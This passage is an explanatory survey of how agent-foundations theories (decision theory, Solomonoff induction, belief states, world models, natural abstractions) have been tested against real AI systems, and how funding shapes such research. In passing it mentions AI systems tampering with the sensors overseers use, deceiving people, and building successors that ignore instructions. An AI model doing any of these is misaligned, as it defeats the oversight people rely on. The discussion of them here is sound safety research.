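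A better version would state the predictor's accuracy and vary it. With $1,001 in the closed box, a causal agent takes both boxes at every accuracy, an evidential or functional agent switches from both boxes to only the closed one when accuracy passes 99.95%, and a model reciting a slogan gives the same answer throughout. The smoking case could then separate evidential from functional agents. DTBench's scoring can make few of these distinctions, because it sorts answers by whether they agree with evidential theory, causal theory, both or neither.

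Stated opinions can also change with the wording of the prompt. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the default wording and one box when told to ignore what philosophers think.

### Training a model towards causal decision theory

Another LessWrong post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, reports an experiment that changed how a model acted and then examined its opinions. The model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two, so each gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if neither does.

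The experimenters ran the model 16 times on each prompt, scored every run against the other 15, and reinforced the runs that did better than average. Suppose half of the runs cooperate. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07 points, while a defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection, and it does so for any mixture of cooperators and defectors. Eventually every run defects and scores zero, although each would have scored one point if all had cooperated.

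The effect within the game follows from the arithmetic, but the arithmetic does not settle whether the effect would spread beyond the game, a question Oesterheld and colleagues had raised in 2024. After 70 steps of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to answer that causal decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed in the other direction. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with one's twin, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 runs, though it had never done so before training.

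Of all the decision-theory studies here, this one comes closest to meeting the four requirements. Its prediction was worked out beforehand, and the rival explanation, that capable models favour one-boxing because it is right, gave no reason to expect the shift. According to the post, the experimenters designed the games to make the effect easy to see, no company is likely to train on anything so direct, and developers might easily override the effect by deliberately training a model towards the decision theory they want. One reader who generally prefers functional decision theory thought that this theory, too, probably ought to recommend defection in this setting, so even its supporters may not agree about what it predicts.

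The result weakens the inference from the answers capable models give to what capable agents must come to believe. If 70 training steps on a simple game can change a model's answers this much, the near-unanimous answers of 2026 may reflect how companies happened to train their models. The result doesn't support or undermine any decision theory, since a model's shift to causal reasoning is not an argument for causal reasoning.

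## Tests of theories about prediction, world models and abstraction

Predictions are easier to test than preferences. Anyone can compare a predictor's probabilities with what happened next, but researchers have to infer a model's preferences from answers that can change with the wording of a question. Theories about how an agent should predict, and about what it has to know, have therefore been tested more directly on real systems than decision theory has. Some of these theories come from agent foundations, and others from physics and machine learning.

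### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor assigns every program a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. It discards programs that contradict the data so far and takes a weighted average of the predictions of the rest.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs fit the data 01010101. One is 10 bits long and prints "01" forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints "01" four times, then only 1s. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-16}$, a ratio of 64 to 1, so the predictor gives a probability of 64/65, or about 98%, that the next digit is 0.

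A short calculation shows why people admire this rule. Let $\mu$ be the process that really produces the data, and let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The probability $M(x)$ that the ideal predictor gives to a sequence $x$ is a weighted sum over all programs, so it is at least as large as the term for $\mu$:

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K}\mu(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K.$$

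The quantity $-\log_2 M(x)$ is the predictor's total *log loss*, a penalty in bits for assigning low probability to what happened. Someone who knew the true process from the start would do better by at most $K$ bits in total, even over a million digits.

No program can fully match this ideal predictor. The basic argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts digits, a second program can run the first and always print the digit it considers less likely. The second program's output follows a definite rule, but the predictor never learns it. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg uses a generalisation of Putnam's argument to show that Solomonoff's approach does not achieve what one would want from a universal predictor. A language model is also a program, so one can claim at most that it approximates Solomonoff's predictor on the sequences that matter.

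### Whether language models approximate it

Several researchers have made that claim. Wan and Mei, in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), use it to explain why language models generalise so well. They also use it to derive a practical method, filling a prompt with the examples the model is least confident about, and report experiments that support the method. But machine learning researchers had long selected uncertain cases for training without relying on Solomonoff's theory, so the method's success is only weak evidence for the theory.

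Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, uses in his own work the idea that in-context learning in language models approximates Solomonoff's predictor. He had seen no convincing evidence for the idea and tried to refute it. His post *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* describes the test. If a language model approximates Solomonoff's predictor, it should be able to predict the output of random programs, even though it learned only from text. Wyeth built on *Learning Universal Predictors*, by Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, which trained networks on the output of a simulated universal Turing machine. He took 10,000 such outputs, wrote them as 0s and 1s separated by commas, and measured the log loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 models from 2019 on each digit.

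Wyeth compared GPT-2 with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and with statistical models that guess the next digit from the last few. Both the transformer and the statistical models had trained on outputs of this sort. That transformer did best, "but not by much", and GPT-2 easily beat the statistical models.

Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, which is some evidence against the claim. Wyeth thought that larger models might need more digits before they settled on the right kind of prediction, and they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences. But most of the sequences were short, so the total score depended mainly on the early digits. The comparison with the specially trained transformer is also rough, because Wyeth trained it for 52,000 steps and the original researchers used 500,000.

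A reader suggested another explanation. A language model that looks for a pattern in its prompt needs an internal language for expressing patterns. If that language is rich enough, simple patterns will take up much more of the space of possibilities than complicated ones. Even a model that guessed patterns at random until one fitted would then produce answers similar to Solomonoff induction's. On this view, Wyeth's result shows that the internal language is rich but does not show how the model searches it. Wyeth ended up unsure whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or "do something else" that works well on the same sequences.

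Wyeth cited the result on LessWrong in August 2025, in reply to Showell's complaint that agent foundations makes no testable predictions. The result partly answers the complaint, since GPT-2 could have lost to the statistical models. But Wyeth had predicted only that the models would do "reasonably well", and neither the comment nor the post gives a score that would have counted as failure. He called the link to the theory "very loose" and said he was working on a better example.

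### Training on random computations

Wyeth also mentioned a paper he had not yet looked into, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) by Bloem, a machine learning researcher who wanted to train models with less real data. Bloem starts from the old joke that a monkey at a typewriter will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare. A monkey at a computer will produce them sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them. Passing random noise through a random computation adds structure to it, and some of the same structure may occur in real data.

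Bloem's procedure was as follows:

1. Fill a store with strings of random characters and strings that repeat a single character.
2. Create a small neural network with random weights, give it strings from the store, and have it write new ones.
3. Put the new strings back in the store, so that later networks process them again.
4. Train a transformer to predict the next character in strings drawn from the store, and use a new random network for each batch.

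After training the transformer on about 20 million strings, Bloem tested it on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which it had been trained on. It did better on every test than random guessing, which scores 8 bits per character. On the real texts it also did substantially better than statistical models given the same preceding characters, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. When Bloem trained one of the transformers further on Wikipedia or Linux source code, it reached about the same final score as a network trained from scratch, but needed about a million fewer real examples.

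The failures are more informative about Solomonoff's theory. In one test, each block of six random bits is followed by the same six in reverse. Half of the characters are therefore predictable, so a perfect predictor needs only half a bit per character, and a very short program can describe the rule. Bloem's transformer did not solve it, and on most of the artificial tests it did no better than the statistical models. He wrote that a truly universal model would have no trouble with such tasks, and that calling his method universal was "a slight overstatement".

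The transformer may instead have learned a collection of general rules of thumb. For example, Bloem mentions that a character common at the start of a text will probably be common at the end. A predictor with many such rules could do well on Wikipedia and still miss the reversed bits. This explanation fits Bloem's finding that random neural networks produced better training data than random programs, although random programs are closer to Solomonoff's definition. Bloem thinks this may be because neural networks run faster on modern hardware, or because the functions they compute happen to suit human language.

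### Small average errors and large rare ones

Wyeth and Bloem measured average loss, which can be misleading when a predictor is used for planning. Agent foundations researchers care about Solomonoff's predictor partly because AIXI, the ideal agent, uses it to plan. Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines what an agent can rely on if its predictor is only approximately right.

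Suppose a network's average loss on its training data is $\eta$ bits worse than the ideal. An environment whose shortest description is $K$ bits long makes up only about $2^{-K}$ of the ideal mixture. The network might make nearly all of its mistakes there, and the ideal predictor would still need up to about $K$ bits to recognise the environment. Apart from constant factors, the network's total error in that environment can be as large as

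$$K + \eta\,2^{K}.$$

If $K$ is 20 and $\eta$ is 0.001, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,000. Li and Teng had already proved this for a predictor that only observes. Suwandi adds an agent that chooses its actions. If the agent always takes an action that occurs in one training episode in a hundred, the second term can be up to a hundred times larger. An agent that plans with a faulty model may well choose such an action, because the planner favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments have errors of this order.

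Suwandi therefore warns that describing transformers as approximate Solomonoff predictors does "not certify" the bound on $\eta$ for any system in use. Anyone applying a theorem about ideal agents to a language model would have to show how close the model is to the ideal and which situations its training covered. This changes the theory by replacing a condition that no program can meet with conditions that one might meet. Suwandi started from the fact that anyone who builds one of these ideal agents has to use an approximation, not from an experiment.

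### Belief states inside a transformer

A more precise test came from computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory to predict what they would find inside a neural network in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Several of them work at Simplex and PIBBSS, research groups concerned with AI safety, but the mathematics is older than agent foundations.

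The theory applies to a process that moves between hidden states and prints a symbol each time it moves. One of their examples prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A predictor that starts reading in the middle doesn't know which step comes next, so it has to keep a probability for each. At first each step has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the predictor then reads a 1. The digit came either from the step that always prints 1 or from the random step, which prints 1 half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1. The next step is therefore the random one with probability 2/3, and the one that prints 0 with probability 1/3. Applying the same reasoning to other sequences gives these beliefs:

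| Digits read so far | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities about the next step make up a *belief state*. They add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. In general, if the row of probabilities is $b$ and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of chances of moving from one state to another while printing $x$, then reading $x$ changes the belief to

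$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{\text{the sum of the entries of } b\,T^{(x)}}.$$

After "0, 1" and after "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. An ideal predictor has to keep track of which pair it saw, even if its score depends only on the next digit, because the difference will affect its prediction one step later.

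Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such a process would store the belief state in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They looked for a linear map, meaning a fixed weighted sum for each coordinate, from 64 activations to the correct probabilities. When plotted, the map's outputs closely resembled the fractal.

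With 64 numbers to combine, an experimenter might be able to produce almost any shape, so Shai and colleagues checked whether the fractal was an artefact of the fitting. The fractal appeared only gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so they no longer matched their inputs, the best map put every point at the centre of the triangle.

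The fractal could also appear if the network stored only the probabilities for the next symbol, because for this process those probabilities follow the belief states closely. Shai and colleagues therefore tested another process, which generates two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between belief states matched distances inside the network with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The belief states did not show up in any single layer, only in the combined activations of all the layers. The theory allows for this, but combining the layers also gave the researchers another chance to find a match.

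This test meets nearly all the requirements in the previous section, including a prediction that a rival account does not share. A failure would have refuted the claim that training leads transformers to store beliefs in this way, but not the mathematics of ideal prediction. The claim does not follow from the theory, since a transformer built by hand predicts the 36-state process perfectly without storing the belief states linearly.

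The systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Real language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 entries, and nobody can calculate the correct belief states for English. A network could not store that many belief states separately, so it would have to compress them in a way the theory did not yet describe. Shai and colleagues also point out that they found the belief states but did not show that the network uses them in its computation.

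In June 2024 Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, including Shai, studied how transformers compute belief states. A transformer gathers information from earlier symbols in parallel, so a layer cannot simply apply the updating rule to one symbol after another. Piotrowski and colleagues changed the equations for ideal prediction to allow for this limit, and the new equations predicted the shapes that appear partway through the network. They kept the definition of a belief state but revised the theory of what a real predictor computes. Fernand0 would presumably call this an application and not part of the theory, but it is the sort of exchange between theory and observation that many critics want. It concerns only prediction, since these networks have no goals.

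### Agents that must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does deal with goals. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and presented the paper at a leading machine learning conference, so the result comes from outside agent foundations. It still has the form that Altair and others hope for, a theorem about any agent of a certain kind. The theorem bears on an old dispute in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent machines do not need an internal model of the world, because they can sense the world and react to it.

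The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the chances of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances. People can give the agent goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in a required order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this one places conditions on how well the agent performs its tasks rather than on its preferences.

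A world model here means an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. According to the theorem, someone who knows only how the agent behaves can work out estimates with

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is one half and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps.

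The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and a researcher wants to know how often. The researcher tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times and to make the door open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The agent's first action must show which it is attempting. A competent agent will choose "more than $k$" if $k$ is small and "at most $k$" if $k$ is large. If it switches when $k$ is around 70, the door must open about 70% of the time. The researcher can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state and action, without looking inside the agent.

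Richens and colleagues also prove that this is impossible for an agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is.

They then tried the method on trained agents that did not meet the assumptions. These agents failed badly at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but their average failure rate was low. The method could have failed on these agents, but as they learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does in the theorem.

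The word "contain" in the paper's title can be read in a weaker sense than most people would expect. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent holds enough information for someone to work out the environment's probabilities. An agent could consist of an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. A researcher could work out the probabilities from this table, but the agent would never consult a model. To show that an agent uses the information, someone would have to examine the agent's workings, as Shai and colleagues began to do for belief states.

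The bound is also weak for rare events. If an action causes a disaster one time in a thousand, the bound permits an error of about 0.007 for an agent that handles 51-step goals, seven times the probability itself. The agent could meet the conditions without having learned that the danger exists, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to extract its world model as a safety check.

Most real environments are not fully visible, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to both cases and shows that it also holds for less general agents. One can still recover a model from an agent that acts partly at random, but the model is less accurate. These changes brought the theorem's definition of an agent closer to existing systems, and making them took no new measurement,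 only the familiar fact that such systems exist.

### Natural abstractions

The idea of "natural abstractions" in the Tokyo lecturer's questions comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agent foundations. He hypothesizes that the structure of the world would lead people, AI systems and perhaps aliens to the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he explains why this would help with safety. If researchers understood which concepts an AI must have, they could learn to find them inside it, look for one that describes what people want, and make that the AI's goal.

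In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell gave the idea a new mathematical form, the *natural latent*. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A quantity $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once somebody knows $\Lambda$, learning about $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: somebody can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

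The bias of a coin is an example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two series of a thousand flips each. You can estimate the bias quite accurately from either series, and once you know the bias, seeing one series doesn't help you predict the other.

The conditions matter because two learners whose concepts meet both of them can translate each other's concepts. Suppose Alice's concept meets the mediation condition and Bob's meets the redundancy condition exactly. Bob can calculate his concept from $X_1$ or from $X_2$ and get the same answer. Given Alice's concept, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so Bob's two answers are independent too. Since they are also always equal, they must be constant once Alice's concept is known, which means that her concept determines his. If both concepts meet both conditions, Bob's also determines Alice's. The proof assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities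 of what they observe. It does not establish that any person or network has concepts of this type, so that part of the hypothesis needs evidence.

Wentworth's early attempts to test the idea of natural abstractions had mixed results. *The Plan 2022 Update* and its comments record that he and Jeffery Andrade both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules, and that this "basically did not work". A more limited calculation on a small network that generates handwritten digits went well. Wentworth said that he and Lorell redefined the concept the next year because the older mathematics could not handle approximation. He did not attribute the change to failed tests.

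The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from outside the field. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT compared models trained on images with models trained on text, and found that more capable models agreed more about which things are similar. Agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that is a lot. The cause is also unclear. The models might share human concepts because they learned from photographs and text that people produced.

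One critic tested the hypothesis against history. Temperature and entropy look like perfect examples of natural abstractions, but nobody in 1600 had a precise concept of either, although people then were as intelligent as people now. This counts against the idea that every intelligent learner must find these concepts, but less against the idea that learners with similar evidence and enough time will find them. An AI trained on modern physics textbooks would have both. But Wentworth's plan requires a particular AI system to use the concepts, not merely to have them available.

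### The image editor

In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to turn the theory into a product, an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head, for example, without changing the rest of the picture. Wentworth wanted a product because users would show him how well the theory worked in practice, and he could then improve it. He therefore holds, and has acted on, the middle position that Fernand0 calls meaningless.

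The editor did not work very well. Its results were about as good as Wentworth's earlier ones with handwritten digits, but at that time he had been satisfied if anything in the picture moved naturally. By his account, he and Lorell had tried the easiest and crudest method at every step, hoping to get lucky or to learn from the failure. They learned very little, and he came to regard the project as a major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid flow also produced nothing notable.

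The anonymous critic under Altair's post on LessWrong called the editor a failure and Wentworth's only attempt to make something practical. The critic also quoted *The Plan 2022 Update*, where Wentworth wrote that theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice more slowly, and called this "a potential red flag for theory coming decoupled from reality". He was not yet worried, because the difference was small. When a reader asked about it two years later, he said that putting the theory into practice had been about as difficult as he expected.

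The critic is right that the attempt failed, but the failure is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell could not tell whether the network lacked natural latents or their crude method had missed them. Shai and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing processes simple enough that they could calculate the right answer in advance. Nobody can do that for photographs of people, but a researcher could do it for artificial pictures generated from a few known quantities, such as the position and colour of a ball. The researcher could then check whether a network trained on those pictures stores the quantities that meet the two conditions and not the others.

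## How funding and evaluation favour results that outsiders can judge

Wentworth built his image editor to learn from its users how well his theory worked. Funders of agent foundations need such evidence more than he does, because most of them can't judge a theory of agency by reading it. They look at experiments, publications and whether other researchers take up the work, as Open Philanthropy and Dewey did when they assessed MIRI. A funder could accept Fernand0's argument and still want this evidence, since funders have to commit money long before anyone has finished the theory.

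### What a researcher must show, and by when

New people in AI safety often get support for only a few months at a time. Manifund's *PIBBSS affiliate program funding 6 months 6 affiliates or more* is a funding appeal to bring academics from other fields into safety research for half a year. MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety, runs a 12-week programme for founders that can be extended by 6 to 12 months. Altair estimates that a theory of agency takes far longer, so someone like him would have to apply for money several times with little that an outsider could recognise as progress.

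A calculation with invented numbers shows what this does to a field. Suppose 100 people start on hard theoretical problems and 100 on easier experimental ones. In any year, a theorist has a 30% chance of producing something that a funder can see is progress, and an experimenter has an 80% chance. If the funder renews only the grants of people who have something to show each year, the numbers left after three years are

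$$100 \times 0.3^3 \approx 3 \text{ theorists} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100 \times 0.8^3 \approx 51 \text{ experimenters}.$$

These numbers don't depend on which group's problems matter. A funder who waited three years to evaluate them would find that about 66 theorists and 99 experimenters had produced at least one result. But that funder would also have paid for three years of work by 34 theorists who had produced none, some of whom never would.

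Research is most at risk when its early stages produce nothing to publish, as when a theorist tries a definition of agency and finds out after a year why it fails. A theorist who expects a review in six months has a reason to prove a small theorem from an existing definition instead, or to leave theory for experiments.

### Wentworth's postmortem

Wentworth describes the result in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), comparing the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see, although he lost them in the park. In his main example, two graduates each spend a few months on a problem. One studies *eliciting latent knowledge*, or how to get an AI system to report what it knows. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. The other studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right.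 He gets some small results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding, although nobody has compared the importance of the two problems.

Wentworth thinks people also turn away from hard problems without pressure from funders. Someone who studies latent knowledge may notice that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without reliable feedback, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by saying that the easier version is a useful first step.

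He assumes that most of the field has drifted in this way and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also admits that the selection effect would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. One later reviewer on LessWrong wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is people rightly preferring problems they can solve. The reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought that people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

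Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says tend to see a way into the hard problems at once, and to give them a community mostly separate from the existing field. A commenter replied that physicists may do well for another reason, which is that experiments tell them when a theory is wrong. The commenter was half-tempted on some days to call theoretical work the real streetlighting, because its mathematics gives claims about the world a look of rigour that toy models can't justify. (The commenter also admitted to not fully endorsing this.)

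The reply has some force against agent foundations, because theorists can also choose problems for being easy, as when they study ideal agents because they lack the mathematics for realistic ones. A theorist who proves many results about ideal agents will satisfy a funder who counts papers, but may be as far from the important problem as Wentworth's second graduate. Experimenters at least find out quickly when a method doesn't do what it was designed to do, while a theorist with the wrong definition can go on proving true theorems for years.

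Funders may also judge a theory by whether its founders still believe in it. A researcher whom MIRI had supported wrote that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that all similar approaches were doomed. That inference is weak because it rests on the experience of one group, which the researcher thought suffered from some degree of "echo-chamberism".

### How many people work on theory

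A September 2025 count of AI safety organisations found about 620 people in technical research, roughly twice an earlier estimate for 2022. Three active organisations in the count specialised in agent foundations, with eight people in total: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL (where Kosoy works) and one at Orthogonal. Groups that study the internal workings of AI models had about 120 people, and groups that test what models can do had 100. MIRI had ten people in agent foundations until 2024, and the count now lists it under advocacy.

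The categories are rough. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, as is Simplex, which tested the theory of belief states. The count also leaves out most independent researchers, such as Wentworth, and academics whose employers do not describe themselves as AI safety organisations. But adding Simplex, PIBBSS and two other groups that do theoretical or interdisciplinary work brings the total to only 24, or less than 4%.

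The small share does not show that funders neglect theory, since few people may be qualified for it, or funders may have judged correctly that it is less promising. A general shortage of money is an unlikely cause, because MATS's *Founding and field-building* claims that the money available is growing faster than organisations' ability to spend it. MATS was recruiting people to start such organisations, however, so it had a reason to stress this. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research in 21 areas. Most involved experiments on language models, but the list included theoretical work on what kinds of behaviour training tends to produce. Funders can connect a proposal on that subject with existing systems more easily than one on the definition of an agent.

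### Problems that decision makers can't see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argued that work on problems which are easy to recognise can do harm. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. His argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand is obviously unsolved.
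2. Researchers who solve a legible problem therefore bring the release forward.
3. This leaves less time for the illegible problems, which the leaders don't know they should wait for.
4. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

Wei Dai adds that funders and researchers are likely to overlook the problems that leaders can't see. In a follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), he lists problems he has spent years trying to make clear to others. One is that AI systems will need to be competent at philosophy for people to rely on them for safety research.

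Commenters disputed the argument's first step. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems despite problems that everyone can see, solving those problems makes the systems safer without bringing the release forward. The commenter also worried that legibility might be a fairly good guide to importance, in which case the argument would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Wei Dai himself mentions an objection, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve some legible problems first to learn how to solve the others.

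A problem can be hard for outsiders to understand even when its solution can be checked. Few policymakers would understand why logical uncertainty matters, but any competent logician can check the theorem in *Logical Induction*. By contrast, everyone can see why deception by AI models matters, but it may be very hard to confirm that somebody has fixed it. A funder who asks for results that outsiders can judge therefore does not rule out obscure problems in principle. In practice, though, a researcher may spend the first few years just working out what the problem is, with no results to judge.

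If Wei Dai is right, theorists have reason to run some experiments to make a problem legible to outsiders rather than to test theorems. Policymakers who would never read a proof about agents and their successors might understand a demonstration in which an AI system builds a successor that ignores its instructions, even if theorists learn nothing new from it.

### Review, prizes and recruiting academics

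Funders can judge theory without asking for experiments. In the 2016 reviews, experts found gaps in a proof and said how hard each result was, but they disagreed about what the results were for. Such reviews are less useful for work that only a few insiders follow. In the dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (MacDermott, Gietelink Oldenziel and Ammann, 2023), Gietelink Oldenziel says he thinks much of scientific progress comes from small groups who build up very specific knowledge over many years and look opaque from outside. But he warns that there are also "many False Prophets", including frauds and people who are sincerely on the wrong track. In either case, an outsider may see a confident group with partial results that few others can follow.

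He proposes funding research the way a venture capitalist invests, by making many different and very specific bets. A funder who does this doesn't need to know in advance which group is right, but still has to decide when to stop funding each one, and will again look for visible results when making that decision.

A prize lets a funder pay only for success, which works if people can agree on what success would be. Each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics carries a million dollars, and experts can recognise a correct solution. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center also offered prizes, for methods of eliciting latent knowledge. It judged proposals largely by whether anyone could describe a case in which they would fail, and paid out $274,000. This test can expose a bad idea without an experiment, but when a proposal passes, that shows only that the judges haven't thought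 of a counterexample. A prize for the right definition of an agent would be harder to offer, because people don't agree on which cases the definition has to fit.

MacDermott suggested bringing in established academics through a scheme he called "Reverse MATS". MATS pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. In his version, a junior person who knows the safety literature would assist a senior researcher in a field such as information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for a connection between that field and AI safety. The junior partner could catch mistakes that are obvious only to people in AI safety, such as assuming that an AI system will adopt as its goal whatever its training rewards.

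Senior academics could tell whether a piece of agent foundations work is new and competent by the standards of their own fields, but not necessarily whether it helps with AI safety. Ammann had seen people become absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" without connecting them to risks from AI. Recruiting academics can also reproduce the bias that Wentworth complains about. Gietelink Oldenziel says that winning an academic over requires showing that the problem is tractable, interesting and open to the methods the academic already knows. Someone recruited this way will naturally work on the part of the problem that suits those methods.

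None of the three speakers treated theory and observation as alternatives. Ammann wanted close exchange between agent foundations and applied work such as interpretability. Gietelink Oldenziel wanted recruits who believe in theory, but listed a lack of interest in how deep learning works in practice as a common failing.

### Checking proofs by computer

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step of an argument. An outsider who trusts Lean can then accept a theorem without following the proof. This would have saved the 2016 reviewers from searching for gaps. The outsider still has to confirm that the code proves the claim in the paper.

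A recent case shows that this can go wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations for moving fluids, and published Lean code with the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't correspond to the written proof, so the computer had checked something other than the argument people were reading. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different ones.

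Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than writing it for people. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes an 18-page paper that cited a deep earlier result. That result wasn't in Lean's standard library, so the Lean version had to prove it from first principles. Theorists who define new concepts may often have to do this extra work.

Lean forces authors to state their definitions and assumptions exactly, as the critic who compared agent foundations with continental philosophy wanted. Readers can then look for an assumption that fails, such as the one in Richens and colleagues' theorem that the environment is fully visible. But Lean will accept a definition of "agent" that fits nothing in the world, so someone still has to compare the definition with actual agents, or with the agents people expect to build.

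### When proofs become cheap

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI grouped the results it considered significant into 372 families. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

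OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It revised another 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, one of which had been verified in Lean. Across the release, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thinks some may contain serious errors.

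Readability was a separate problem. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of its mathematician author tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". A correct proof that experts can't follow settles whether a statement is true, but it does little for a field like agent foundations, where researchers want proofs because they are supposed to reduce confusion.

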